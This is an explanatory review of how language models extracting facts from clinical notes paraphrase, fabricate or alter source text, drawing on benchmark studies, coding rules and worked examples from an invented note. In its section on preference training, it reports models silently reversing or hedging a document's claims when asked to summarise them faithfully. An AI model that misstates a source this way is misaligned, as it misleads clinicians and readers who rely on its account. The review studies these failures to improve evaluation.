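# Faithfulness of language models that extract information from clinical notes: paraphrase, added content and claims of verbatim output

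## What it means to extract from a clinical note faithfully

Clinical information extraction is the task of finding facts in the free text of medical records and putting them into a form that people or software can search, count and compare. The free text is mostly clinical notes, such as the admission histories, progress notes and discharge summaries that doctors, nurses and therapists type or dictate about their patients. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models for this task. These programs learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and generate new text in response to an instruction. When asked for the diagnoses in a note, a model generates text that may match the note character for character or reword it, and may also contain something that no clinician wrote. An extraction is *faithful* if the note supports it and it preserves the note's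 negation, certainty, timing and subject (the person whom the statement concerns).

Hospitals keep diagnosis codes and laboratory results in structured tables, but *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* points out that notes hold relevant details missing from those tables. Researchers are often the ones who want these details. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, give the examples of describing thyroid nodules from ultrasound reports and recording carotid artery wall thickness, which many projects still do by having staff read charts. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, wanted to screen patients for studies and maintain a registry of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs.

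### What clinical notes contain

The following note is invented, but its style is ordinary:

> 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP. Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48. ?CHF, echo pending.

Written out in full, the note describes a 62-year-old man who has had shortness of breath for three days and reports no chest pain. His clinicians have withheld his usual metoprolol (25 milligrams twice a day), a drug that slows the heart, because his heart rate was 48 beats a minute. They suspect congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and are waiting for an ultrasound of the heart. This reading depends on knowing the setting. "Held" means withheld, though a lay reader might take it to mean continued, and "CP", read here as chest pain, could stand for cerebral palsy in a children's neurology clinic.

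Clinicians abbreviate to save time. In *Diagnosis decoded*, an analysis of the diagnosis sections of German discharge summaries, 92% of the sections had at least one abbreviation, and abbreviations made up 14.5% of all words. Some abbreviations have several meanings. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* gives the example of "MS", which can mean morphine sulfate or multiple sclerosis. Most are less ambiguous. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* classes about 19% of the short forms in its test notes as moderately to highly ambiguous, and some of those have closely related meanings, such as "trach" for either the operation or the tube.

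Clinical notes also record many problems that the patient does not have. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) annotated 1,588 notes for problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, along with modifiers such as negation, certainty, severity and dosage. Their training notes from UT Physicians, a Texas medical practice, contained 85,457 problems and 46,218 links between a problem and a negation, so roughly half of the problems were recorded as absent. In their intensive care notes, the proportion was closer to a fifth. The same UT Physicians notes contained only 551 markers of certainty, so a system could ignore doubt altogether and its average score would barely fall.

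A condition mentioned in a note may also belong to someone other than the patient. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, which covers Chinese medical records, separates risk factors that are present, absent or possible in the patient from those of another person, as in "the patient's brother has diabetes".

Clinicians also copy text forward from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that more than half of the text in over 100 million notes was duplicate. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 progress notes from one American intensive care unit and found that copied text made up half of what residents (doctors in training) put in their notes. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes by residents with medication records, laboratory results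 and other primary data, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes.

### Labelling positions and generating text

Older extraction systems were developed around shared tasks, in which many research groups worked on the same notes. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* describes several from the American i2b2 programme. In the 2009 task, systems had to extract every medication with its dosage, frequency, duration and reason. In the 2010 task, they had to find the problems, tests and treatments in a note and, in a separate step, decide whether each problem was present, absent or possible.

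The usual method for the first step was sequence labelling. Software splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder model such as BERT, which represents each token using the text on both sides of it, then tags every token as B for the beginning of an item, I for the inside of one or O for everything else. In "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", it might tag "25" as B-strength and "mg" as I-strength. A run of such tags marks a *span*, a continuous stretch of the note, and ordinary software copies out the characters between its start and end positions. The system can pick the wrong stretch, cut it off too early or give it the wrong label, but it cannot return a dose that is absent from the note, because it does not generate text.

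A generative model works differently. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Clinical insights*, give the standard formula for the probability of a sequence of words:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A language model generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the instruction, the note and the output so far, and the software around it selects one. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the selected tokens. Once the output has reached "metoprolol", the note makes "25" very likely to come next, but "50" keeps some probability, and nothing in the basic procedure rules it out.

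In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) compared generative models with labelling systems on published Japanese case reports, which are more carefully written than routine notes. They told nine open-weight generative models to copy the shortest original expression for each item. With no task-specific training, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.337, against about 0.84 for two trained BERT systems. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses items or returns wrong ones.) After training on the same sentences, the eight larger generative models scored between 0.88 and 0.91, but only when the output limit was high enough. When it was set to 900 tokens, the output for about a fifth of the sentences exceeded it, and those sentences contained roughly half of the items. Labelling systems avoid this problem because they don't write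 out their answers.

Generation is therefore not always less accurate. Hu and colleagues also found this with the older Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. On notes from hospitals absent from the training data, the largest Llama 3 model scored 0.872 on finding items, compared with 0.798 for BERT, although BERT made fewer errors about where an item begins and ends. Generation makes different kinds of error possible, which a single accuracy score does not show.

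Generative models are usually asked only for the extracted text, which is then searched for in the note. Asking them for character positions too has worked poorly in some tests. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) tried five output formats with small open models on general and molecular-biology text. On the two general-domain sets without overlapping items, the average F1 was about 92 out of 100 when models repeated the sentence with brackets around each item, but about 54 when they had to give start and end positions as character counts. *AAbAAC* (2026), which presents a corpus on autoimmunity, reports that its team did not ask the medical model MedGemma for character positions because early tests seemed unreliable. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may count better. Searching for the text can also fail. In *PVminerLLM*, which concerns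 messages written by patients, between 0.7% and 10% of the returned spans did not occur in the message, depending on the model and its training.

Two other designs partly restore the old guarantee that extracted text occurs in the source. In *pointer selection*, the model returns only the location of a passage, such as a sentence number, and ordinary software copies the text. At each step of generation, *constrained decoding* blocks every token that would break a rule, in this case that the output must occur in the source.

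### Kinds of output from one note

*Verbatim extraction* copies a continuous stretch of the note character for character, apart from stated changes such as collapsed spaces. *Normalisation* deliberately converts text to a standard form, such as by expanding an abbreviation or assigning a code. A *paraphrase* keeps the meaning of the passage but uses different words. *Added content* is anything in the output that the note does not state, whether it is true, plausible or false. An *inference* is added content that the model derived from what the note does state. The following examples apply these terms to possible outputs for the invented note.

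| Output | Passage in the note | Kind | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "denies CP" | denies CP | verbatim extraction | yes |
| "shortness of breath for 3 days" | SOB x3d | normalisation | yes |
| "patient says he has no chest pain" | denies CP | paraphrase | yes |
| "bradycardia caused by metoprolol" | Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48 | inference | only in part |
| "CHF" | ?CHF | lost qualifier | no |
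| "metoprolol 50 mg" | Metoprolol 25 mg | falsification | no |
| "no known drug allergies" | none | fabrication | no |

The inference is hard to classify as faithful or unfaithful. Bradycardia means a slow heart rate, and 48 beats a minute is slow by the usual adult standard, so that half of the output is hard to fault. But the causal claim is a guess that nobody entered in the record, though a cardiologist might well make the same one. The clinicians gave the heart rate as their reason for withholding the drug, which is sensible whatever caused the slow rate, and they may have had another cause in mind.

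The output "CHF" has the opposite problem. It is copied verbatim from the note, but a reader will take it as a diagnosis when the clinicians had only raised it as a question. Verbatim copying ensures that the returned words match the note, but not that they include the context needed to interpret them. A labelling system can therefore make this mistake as easily as a generative one if it marks "CHF" and leaves the question mark outside the span.

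The common checks give different results on these outputs for the same reason. An *exact match* tests whether the returned text occurs in the note as a continuous string, so it accepts "CHF" and rejects "shortness of breath for 3 days". A *fuzzy match* accepts text that is similar enough to some passage of the note, so it can accept "metoprolol 50 mg", which differs from the original in two of sixteen characters. Catching that error, or the missing question mark, requires a *support check*, in which a person or a model judges whether the source passage justifies the extracted statement. A language model that grades another model's output in this way is an *LLM judge*.

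### Faithfulness, medical truth and accuracy on a label

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDSQI-9, which physicians use to grade summaries that language models write from patients' notes. Its rubric defines fabrication as a response with entirely made-up information, including plausible facts that do not exist. Falsification is distorted information, where changing a critical detail makes a fact no longer true to the source notes. In the example given, a clinician states that the last surveillance study was negative for active cancer, but the summary says that the patient still has active disease. The lost question mark in "CHF" would probably count as a falsification too, since under the rubric it is also an error to change the status of an assertion, such as by turning suspected COVID into a diagnosis.

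If a model repeats something clinically implausible that the clinician wrote, the rubric counts this as neither fabrication nor falsification. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls* similarly defines a hallucination as any information that a rater cannot verify in the audio of the recorded telephone call. Both judge the output against the source rather than the patient's actual condition. Grattan and colleagues describe a note in which the two differed. It contained the phrase "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours. A model that extracts this phrase is faithful even though its output is false, whereas silently correcting the phrase would count as adding content, even if the correction is helpful.

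Judging a summary against its source is also difficult. When PDSQI-9 was developed, seven trained physicians graded summaries by GPT-4o and two smaller models of its generation. Their Krippendorff's alpha for accuracy was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The developers attribute this partly to scores clustering near the top of the scale. Summarising itself may add to the difficulty, because a good summary is supposed to connect separate findings. The rubric gives "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence" as a good synthesis of a high blood-sugar result, a metformin prescription and a patient who does not follow dietary advice. Like "caused by metoprolol", the phrase "due to" adds a causal claim that may earn credit in a summary but would be unsupported in an extraction.

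Label accuracy is a third measure, and the one that most extraction studies report. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, had open models look for patients' other illnesses in the notes of 10,659 adults at a Calgary hospital and checked the results against a human chart review. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97% of the conditions that the reviewers had recorded, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were correct. Researchers can use such figures to judge how far to trust yes-or-no answers, but the figures do not measure wording, and an unfaithful output can count as correct. Suppose the man in the invented note turns out to have heart failure. A model that returned "CHF" from this note would be marked correct, even though it had dropped the only sign that his clinicians did not yet know. Chen, He and colleagues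 therefore recommend separately reporting task accuracy, agreement between the extracted value and its source passage, and accuracy of any code.

### Exact words and codes

How much a model may change a note's wording depends on what the user asked for. "Shortness of breath for 3 days" is a good answer if the user wanted plain language, but not if they wanted a quotation. Plain language can help both patients and doctors. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* cites a study in which patients' understanding of ten common abbreviations rose from 62% to 95% once the researchers spelled them out. According to *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters*, up to 47% of general practitioners in a Sydney study misread common abbreviations from hospital letters.

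Coding deliberately moves further from the note's wording. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, assigns standard terms to reports of side effects so that it can group related events, as its *Medical dictionary for regulatory activities* explains. This works only if "SOB", "breathless" and "short of breath" are grouped together. A code should be judged by whether it follows the rules of the coding system, which can depend on facts outside the sentence.

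Whether "?CHF" should be coded as heart failure depends on where the patient was treated. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the American rules for diagnosis codes, forbid outpatient coders from coding a diagnosis that the clinician calls probable, suspected or questionable. They must code what is certain, which for this man would be a symptom such as his shortness of breath. If a hospital inpatient's diagnosis is still uncertain at discharge, the coder treats it as if it existed, according to the guideline text quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. In both settings, dropping the question mark misstates what the clinician thought.

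Drug-safety coders, who use MedDRA, the dictionary behind the Australian terms, work under a stricter rule. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) states that a company may code only the verbatim term in the report and may not interpret it or draw on other sources. A coder who receives the words "slow pulse" can choose the standard term for a slow heart rate, but may not open the patient's chart, find metoprolol and record it as the cause.

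## Why models rewrite text they were asked to copy

Some users need the exact words of a note, for example to code a side effect or check a quotation. A generative model has to regenerate those words one token at a time, and any token can differ from the original. The likelihood of a change depends partly on the length of the passage and on what the model has learned about spelling, answer formats and the world.

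### Copying as repeated prediction

The probability that a model copies a passage perfectly is the product of the probabilities of copying each token correctly. If each of these is p, and the steps are independent, the product for a passage of n tokens is pⁿ. At p = 0.999, or one error in a thousand tokens, about 98% of 20-token passages are copied perfectly, but only 82% of 200-token passages are. Copying 99% of the 200-token passages perfectly would require p to be about 0.99995. A short phrase such as "denies CP" is therefore much more likely to be copied exactly than a paragraph of history.

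Some measured error rates are in this range. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small, older models trained to reproduce persuasive essays word for word while inserting tags around claims and premises. GPT-2 altered 0.23% of the tokens and OPT 0.89%. Llama 3 8B altered between 7% and 8%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used, but most of its errors were breakdowns such as loops and malformed tags. Swapped words made up only 0.28% of its tokens and changed spellings 0.11%. At GPT-2's rate, pⁿ predicts that 63% of 200-token passages would be copied without error. Without task-specific training, when given only a prompt and at most one example, the same models preserved between 3% and 60% of the text, depending on the model and the collection.

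The calculation is only a rough guide, because p is not constant. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, had models of 4 to 8 billion parameters copy exact passages from contracts, biomedical articles and computer code. At each step, they compared the model's score for the correct next token with its score for the strongest alternative. The gap was wide for most correctly copied tokens, and errors clustered where it was narrow. In some errors, the right token scored just below a plausible substitute. In others, the model copied past the end of the requested passage, because the next token of the source still scored slightly above the alternative. Such an overrun in the invented note from the previous section would continue from "HR 48" into "?CHF".

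The share of passages copied without error depends on how evenly errors are spread. Suppose that nine passages in ten have an error rate of 1 in 10,000 tokens, and the tenth has a rate of 91 in 10,000. The average is still one error in 1,000 tokens, but about 90% of 200-token passages are copied without error, compared with 82% if every passage had the average rate. Among the difficult passages, only 16% are. If the difficult passages in clinical notes are the ones with rare drugs and local abbreviations, a good average could conceal poor copying of the text that a reader is least able to reconstruct.

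One error in a passage can also make later ones more likely. Once a model has written "patient" where the note has "pt", its next predictions depend partly on that word, and it may be more likely to write the rest of the sentence in a fuller style. Running the model again is not an independent check, because software often selects the most probable token at every step, and the same note and instruction will then usually produce the same mistake.

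Repeated text also causes copying errors, even in much stronger models. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings made up of two symbols to copy, and lists of measurements to convert into the list format of the Python programming language. All three failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and on longer ones their accuracy often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues propose that models look for an earlier place where the last few tokens were similar and produce whatever came next there, rather than counting along to the matching position in the source. This works well when every stretch of text is distinctive, but repeated stretches offer several places to continue from. In another test, they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some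 of the symbols at random. The more exact repeats remained, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models accurately copied random strings but failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes produced too many, sometimes too few and sometimes none.

Both teams chose their strings to be difficult, and clinicians don't write runs of 300 identical characters. Clinical notes do contain repetition, though. A drug may appear at one dose in the list of home medications and at another in the plan, and text copied forward from earlier notes can leave two paragraphs that differ in only one value. If models copy by matching the surrounding words, they would be most likely to pick up the wrong value in these places, and would then report a real dose from the note with the wrong date.

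### Spelling, abbreviations and output formats

Language models often answer correctly when a question contains typing errors, so they must be able to recover the intended word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) traced this ability to particular neurons and attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The same neurons and heads also process grammar and word forms in general, which suggests that the tendency to correct would not be simple to remove. The experiments tested whether models recognise a misspelt word, not whether they copy it faithfully. But a model that has recovered the intended word has a strong alternative to the word on the page, and Zhang and colleagues found substitutions where an alternative scores close to the original.

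Models probably expand clinical abbreviations for a similar reason. "BID" and "twice a day" mean the same thing, but the longer form is far more common in ordinary text. The user didn't ask for this change, though it is usually harmless. Correcting a misspelled drug name is riskier. If the misspelling resembles both Celebrex, an arthritis drug, and Celexa, an antidepressant, and the model picks one, the reader won't know that the original was ambiguous.

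The output format can also change the text. Developers often request JSON, which stores each value under a named field, because other software can read it easily. Some of the changes are mechanical and reversible, such as replacing a line break inside a value with a backslash followed by the letter n, which JSON requires. The choice of fields matters more. If a note contains "?CHF", a field named "diagnosis" has an obvious place for "CHF" but not for the question mark. If the note gives only "x3d" (for three days), filling a field named "onset date" requires a calculation.

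Some weak evidence suggests that the format around a text affects how faithfully a model copies it, even when the text itself stays the same. Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, gave a model with only 1 billion parameters a fixed answer to repeat. The model repeated it exactly in nine attempts out of nine when the answer followed a marker on a line of its own, but never when it was in quotation marks or a JSON field. The test used JSON as an input format and involved one very small model and text unrelated to medicine, so the result may not hold for the larger models that hospitals would use. Jo also found that the model failed to copy a repetitive answer of 236 tokens but correctly copied a varied one of 232 tokens. In one of the failed copies, "VRAM slack" became "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of computer memory.

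### Redacting hospital records

De-identification, the removal of names, dates and other identifiers from records, is a useful test of copying because the rest of the text should stay unchanged. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) had five language models and four purpose-built tools redact 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a group of Oxford hospitals. Clinicians had marked the identifiers, which made up 3.65% of the words. The researchers told the language models to replace each identifier with a category label and add no other text.

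To look for invented text, they compared each redacted record with the original using two measures of similarity. *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *BLEU*, which researchers first developed for machine translation, counts how many short runs of words the two texts share:

BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

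p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference text, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. An output identical to the reference scores 1.

Neither BLEU nor Levenshtein distance accounts for meaning. For example, the passage "Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48" has eight words. If a model changes "25" to "50", doubling the dose, seven of the eight words still match, along with five of the seven two-word runs, four of the six three-word runs and three of the five four-word runs. BLEU is then 0.71, and the Levenshtein distance is 2. If the model instead changes "held" to "withheld", the passage is clearer but both scores are worse, with a BLEU of 0.50 and a distance of 4.

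A perfect redaction does not score 1 either, because the labels differ from the identifiers they replace. Models' scores should therefore be compared with those of the clinicians' redactions, but a model that left every name in place would score higher than the clinicians.

| Redacted by | BLEU, no examples in the prompt | BLEU, ten examples | Levenshtein distance, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
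| Clinicians | 0.931 | 0.931 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.838 | 0.932 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.259 | 0.693 | 106 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.071 | 0.031 | 742 |

(The clinicians worked without a prompt, so their scores are the same in both columns.)

GPT-4 scored between 0.920 and 0.925 regardless of how many examples it received, very close to the clinicians. Kuo and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen outputs for each model and prompt, and found no added text in GPT-4's. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that adds text to 5% of records would still have about a one in thirteen chance of showing none in a sample of 50.

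Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B scored low for different reasons. Llama-3-8B mainly removed too much, including diagnoses and symptoms. Even with five examples, which gave its best BLEU of 0.769, fewer than 8% of the words it redacted were identifiers. With five examples or fewer, it also added remarks about the task, such as an explanation that the text contained no identifiers. Gemma-7B invented medical history, such as a "prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back", and other outputs contained treatment recommendations or translations into other languages. The researchers had to read the samples because BLEU alone could not distinguish the deleted diagnoses from the invented injury.

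Kuo and colleagues ran these models between April and June 2024, and all five are now old. The results for Gemma-7B in particular are a poor guide to how often a current model would invent an injury. Instructing Gemma-7B to add nothing had little effect because the model was too weak to follow the instruction.

Training can make up for some of that weakness. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 on French emergency triage notes. Prompting alone gave no useful results. After training on about 6,100 notes, Mistral 7B scored above 0.9864 BLEU on 3,000 others, which the researchers interpret as no significant alteration of the text. A score that high rules out wholesale rewriting but not an occasional changed word, because one substitution in the middle of a 130-word record, about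 the average length in the Oxford study, lowers BLEU by only 0.02.

### Rewriting patients' accounts

Models also learn what a clinical document usually contains, and that can lead them to fill gaps. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 cases from medical exam questions and had a model retell each one as a clinician, as a patient worried about money and work, and as a patient who described the illness in terms of family, tradition and metaphor. Open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters then rewrote each account as a clinical case description, with instructions to keep every number and add nothing.

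The models still added a lot of detail. The researchers used software to check 33,000 rewrites by the eleven models that could follow the instructions. When the account was in a patient's voice, 34% of the rewrites stated an age in figures that the account did not give, and half of these ages were at least eight years off. A vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was absent from the account appeared in 29% of rewrites for the patient with money worries, 19% for the other patient and 8% for the clinician's voice. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. Case descriptions normally include such details, and the models seem to have supplied them where the patient had not. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, so some may have come from copies of the question in the models' training data.

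Models of similar size added invented details at very different rates. Gemma 3 12B did so in 5% of its rewrites of patients' accounts, and Ministral 8B in 39%. A hospital could therefore reduce the problem considerably by testing several models before choosing one.

Singh and colleagues also had the models extract the facts into a fixed JSON form, which is closer to ordinary clinical extraction, and measured what the forms omitted. An LLM judge, whose decisions no clinician checked, found that the forms kept 75% of the facts on average and that fewer than 2% of the forms kept them all. Exposures, negative findings and the type of scan often disappeared. Prose rewrites kept more of the facts. For text in the clinician's voice, they kept 96%, compared with 80% for the forms. For text in the patients' voices, they kept just over 80%, compared with just over 70%. Part of this difference came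 from the design of the form, which had no field for exposures or home remedies. The instructions also told the models to leave out references to home remedies.

All of these accounts were synthetic, and the patients' versions were long, chatty and full of metaphor. Real notes are closer to the accounts in the clinician's voice, where the models invented less and kept more of the source. Even so, about one rewrite in twelve contained a measured value that was not in the source.

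### Errors over repeated edits

Small changes can accumulate when one output becomes the next input, as might happen if a model updated the same patient summary after every visit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a set of real documents from 52 professional fields. Each task paired an edit with its reverse. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into files by category, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is an error.

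After 20 interactions, or ten such round trips, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 models was 50%. After a single round trip, the three best had lost 3% to 6%.

Most of the loss came from a few bad rounds, not from the steady decline that pⁿ would predict. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content in the first round trip. Ten independent rounds at that rate would leave 56%, but it kept 71.5%. Drops of at least 10 percentage points in a single round trip accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had suffered at least one such drop. A user who checked a few early outputs could easily see nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly altered it, and a wrong entry is probably harder to notice than a missing one.

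Even one round trip in DELEGATE-52, in which the model reorganises a whole document and then undoes its own work, is harder than extracting a few items from a note once, so the 25% figure should not be read as an error rate for clinical extraction. It is more relevant to records that a model rewrites repeatedly. The figures will also date quickly as models improve. The tested version of GPT 4o, which was 16 months older than GPT 5.4, kept only 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions.

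### Training that favours the model's own beliefs

The errors described so far are failures to do what the user asked, but training can also teach a model to depart from its source. After learning from large bodies of text, most models go through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which they learn to imitate example answers. This is often followed by *preference training*, in which they learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Developers use both stages to make models helpful and to discourage harmful output. An answer that repeats a dangerous falsehood is likely to be marked as worse, even if the user only wanted to know what a document claimed.

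*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect with FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of documents written like reports on large studies. The documents in a pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one version and contradicts it in the other. The researchers asked models for one-sentence summaries, and an LLM judge classified the results. The worst outcome was a silent reversal, in which the summary gives the opposite of the document's claim without any sign of the change. For example, if a document reported that a vaccine causes a disease, the summary would state that the study found no such link.

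The developers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, released versions from each stage of training, which makes the effect of preference training easy to see. On documents about health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social bias, the 70-billion-parameter model silently reversed 6.2% of the contradicting claims after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after preference training. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while the share of hedged ones rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so most of the new errors came without a warning to the reader.

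Safety training was part of the cause. Zahraei and colleagues repeated both stages on a smaller model without the safety examples, and its faithfulness on these sensitive documents improved by 7.5 percentage points after preference training. They also marked the faithful summaries as the better answers, which reduced the difference in faithfulness between agreeable and contradicting documents from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points over the whole dataset.

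Clinical notes rarely create this kind of conflict, because nothing in a model's training indicates whether a particular man's heart rate was 48 or whether he denied chest pain. When the FaithConflict documents concerned questions without a settled answer, the models summarised both versions about equally well. A conflict is more likely when a note records a patient's mistaken belief, an unorthodox treatment or a clinician's error. For example, a note might state that a patient stopped taking insulin because cinnamon had cured his diabetes. That error matters for his care, and a model that corrected it would hide it from the reader.

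Two further tests in the same study are relevant to such a note. In the first, the researchers asked models for the document's main conclusion exactly as stated, which is close to verbatim extraction. Most open models were more faithful on this task than when they summarised, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not. Its gap of 45.4 percentage points between the two kinds of document was the largest in the study. In the second test, seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. With a plain instruction, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, but only 2 of 4,592 responses across all the conditions were silent reversals. The most common problem was hedging, such as reporting a firm statement as something the writer "claims". Zahraei and colleagues attribute the difference to the posts' less authoritative style.

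Clinical notes resemble reports of large studies less than the FaithConflict documents did, so models seem more likely to soften statements in notes than to reverse them, although the study did not include any notes. Softening still matters in a medical record, where "has stopped insulin" and "claims to have stopped insulin" could lead to different decisions. Telling the model to report only what the document states is not a dependable remedy, because it made most of the models more faithful but five of the fifteen less so. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often repeated the claim accurately and then added a separate warning that it was false. Because the instruction prohibited the warning, the model's faithfulness on the sensitive documents fell by 26.3 percentage points.

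## How unsupported details enter an extraction

A copying error alters words that are in the note. A model can also return details that have no counterpart there. Common triggers are a field in the output form that needs a value, a gap that the model treats as a denial, a drug that suggests a diagnosis, an example in the prompt, and a phrase that often appears in similar notes. The invented note has gaps that could lead to all of these:

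> 62 y/o M, SOB x3d, denies CP. Metoprolol 25 mg BID held for HR 48. ?CHF, echo pending.

### Fields that need a value

Suppose a form has a field for the date of the heart ultrasound. The note says only "echo pending", so the field should stay empty, but a model might enter "today" or "within 24 hours". If the software requires a date, the model has to invent one.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Intent Extraction*, found that language models often added a time for a planned action when the clinical note stated none. They were building CIRCA, a dataset of planned actions such as repeat blood tests and follow-up appointments, taken mostly from American hospital notes and the rest from simulated consultations. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Nova Pro) recorded each action along with details such as its timing and reason. The models agreed about timing roughly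 90% of the time, but when a trained annotator checked a sample of 300 actions, only 45% of the timing values were correct, because all three models tended to add times in this way. Keeping only the answers that several models shared would not have removed these errors. Accuracy varied widely by field, with 77% of the conditions and 94% of the reasons correct.

A model can also fill a field with the wrong text from the note. For "current medication", it might return "Metoprolol 25 mg BID", which is verbatim, although the clinicians have withheld the drug. Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error in GPT-4 in *Exploring zero-shot capability of large language models*. An oncologist who reviewed the model's answers on 10 breast cancer notes found that it had returned information from the note that did not answer the question in 19% of cases and had fabricated information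 in less than 1%.

*Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from notes that students wrote for the American medical licensing exam. When the model had to find a statement that an asthma inhaler had brought no relief, it returned "tylenol did not help". A check for exact matches with the note would accept this answer because the words appear there.

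### Silence recorded as "no"

Suppose the form has yes/no fields for chest pain and leg swelling. Answering "no" for chest pain is faithful because the man denies it, but answering "no" for swelling adds content because the note doesn't show that anyone asked or looked. Swollen legs are a common sign of heart failure, so this "no" would count as evidence against the diagnosis his clinicians are investigating.

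Models do not reliably distinguish between notes that record something as absent and notes that do not mention it. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models read discharge summaries from an American hospital and answer "yes", "no" or "not documented" to 17 items, such as shock, cognitive impairment and a palliative care consultation. The three prompts defined the items identically, but one used continuous prose, another told the model to quote the relevant passages first, and the third was a questionnaire.

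On 6,500 summaries, the smaller model, gpt-5.4-nano, changed its answer between prompts 24,523 times. In 68.6% of these disagreements, one prompt produced "no" and the other "not documented". Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The model therefore rarely contradicted itself about a finding, but the prompt often affected whether it treated the finding as mentioned in the summary. Murin used settings that remove random variation, so random token selection does not explain the differences.

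A larger model did not solve the problem. Murin compared gpt-5.4-nano with the full gpt-5.4 on 1,500 summaries using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. After Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91 respectively. Some increase was inevitable, because merging two categories removes any disagreements between them. But the large model did better only after the merger, which suggests that it was better at recognising findings but no better at distinguishing findings the summary denied from those it didn't mention.

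The wording of the prompt clearly affected the answers. At first, the questionnaire produced clusters of answers that conflicted with those from the other two prompts, such as "no" for cognitive impairment where the others gave "not documented". Murin had the larger model rewrite the questionnaire, which reduced the disagreements in these clusters from 547 to 75. Even after the rewrite, the questionnaire more often led the model to record a patient's mental state as "intact" where the quote-first prompt had produced "not documented".

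These results measure consistency rather than accuracy, because nobody checked which answer each summary supported. Three prompts can all answer "no" when no clinician recorded that answer.

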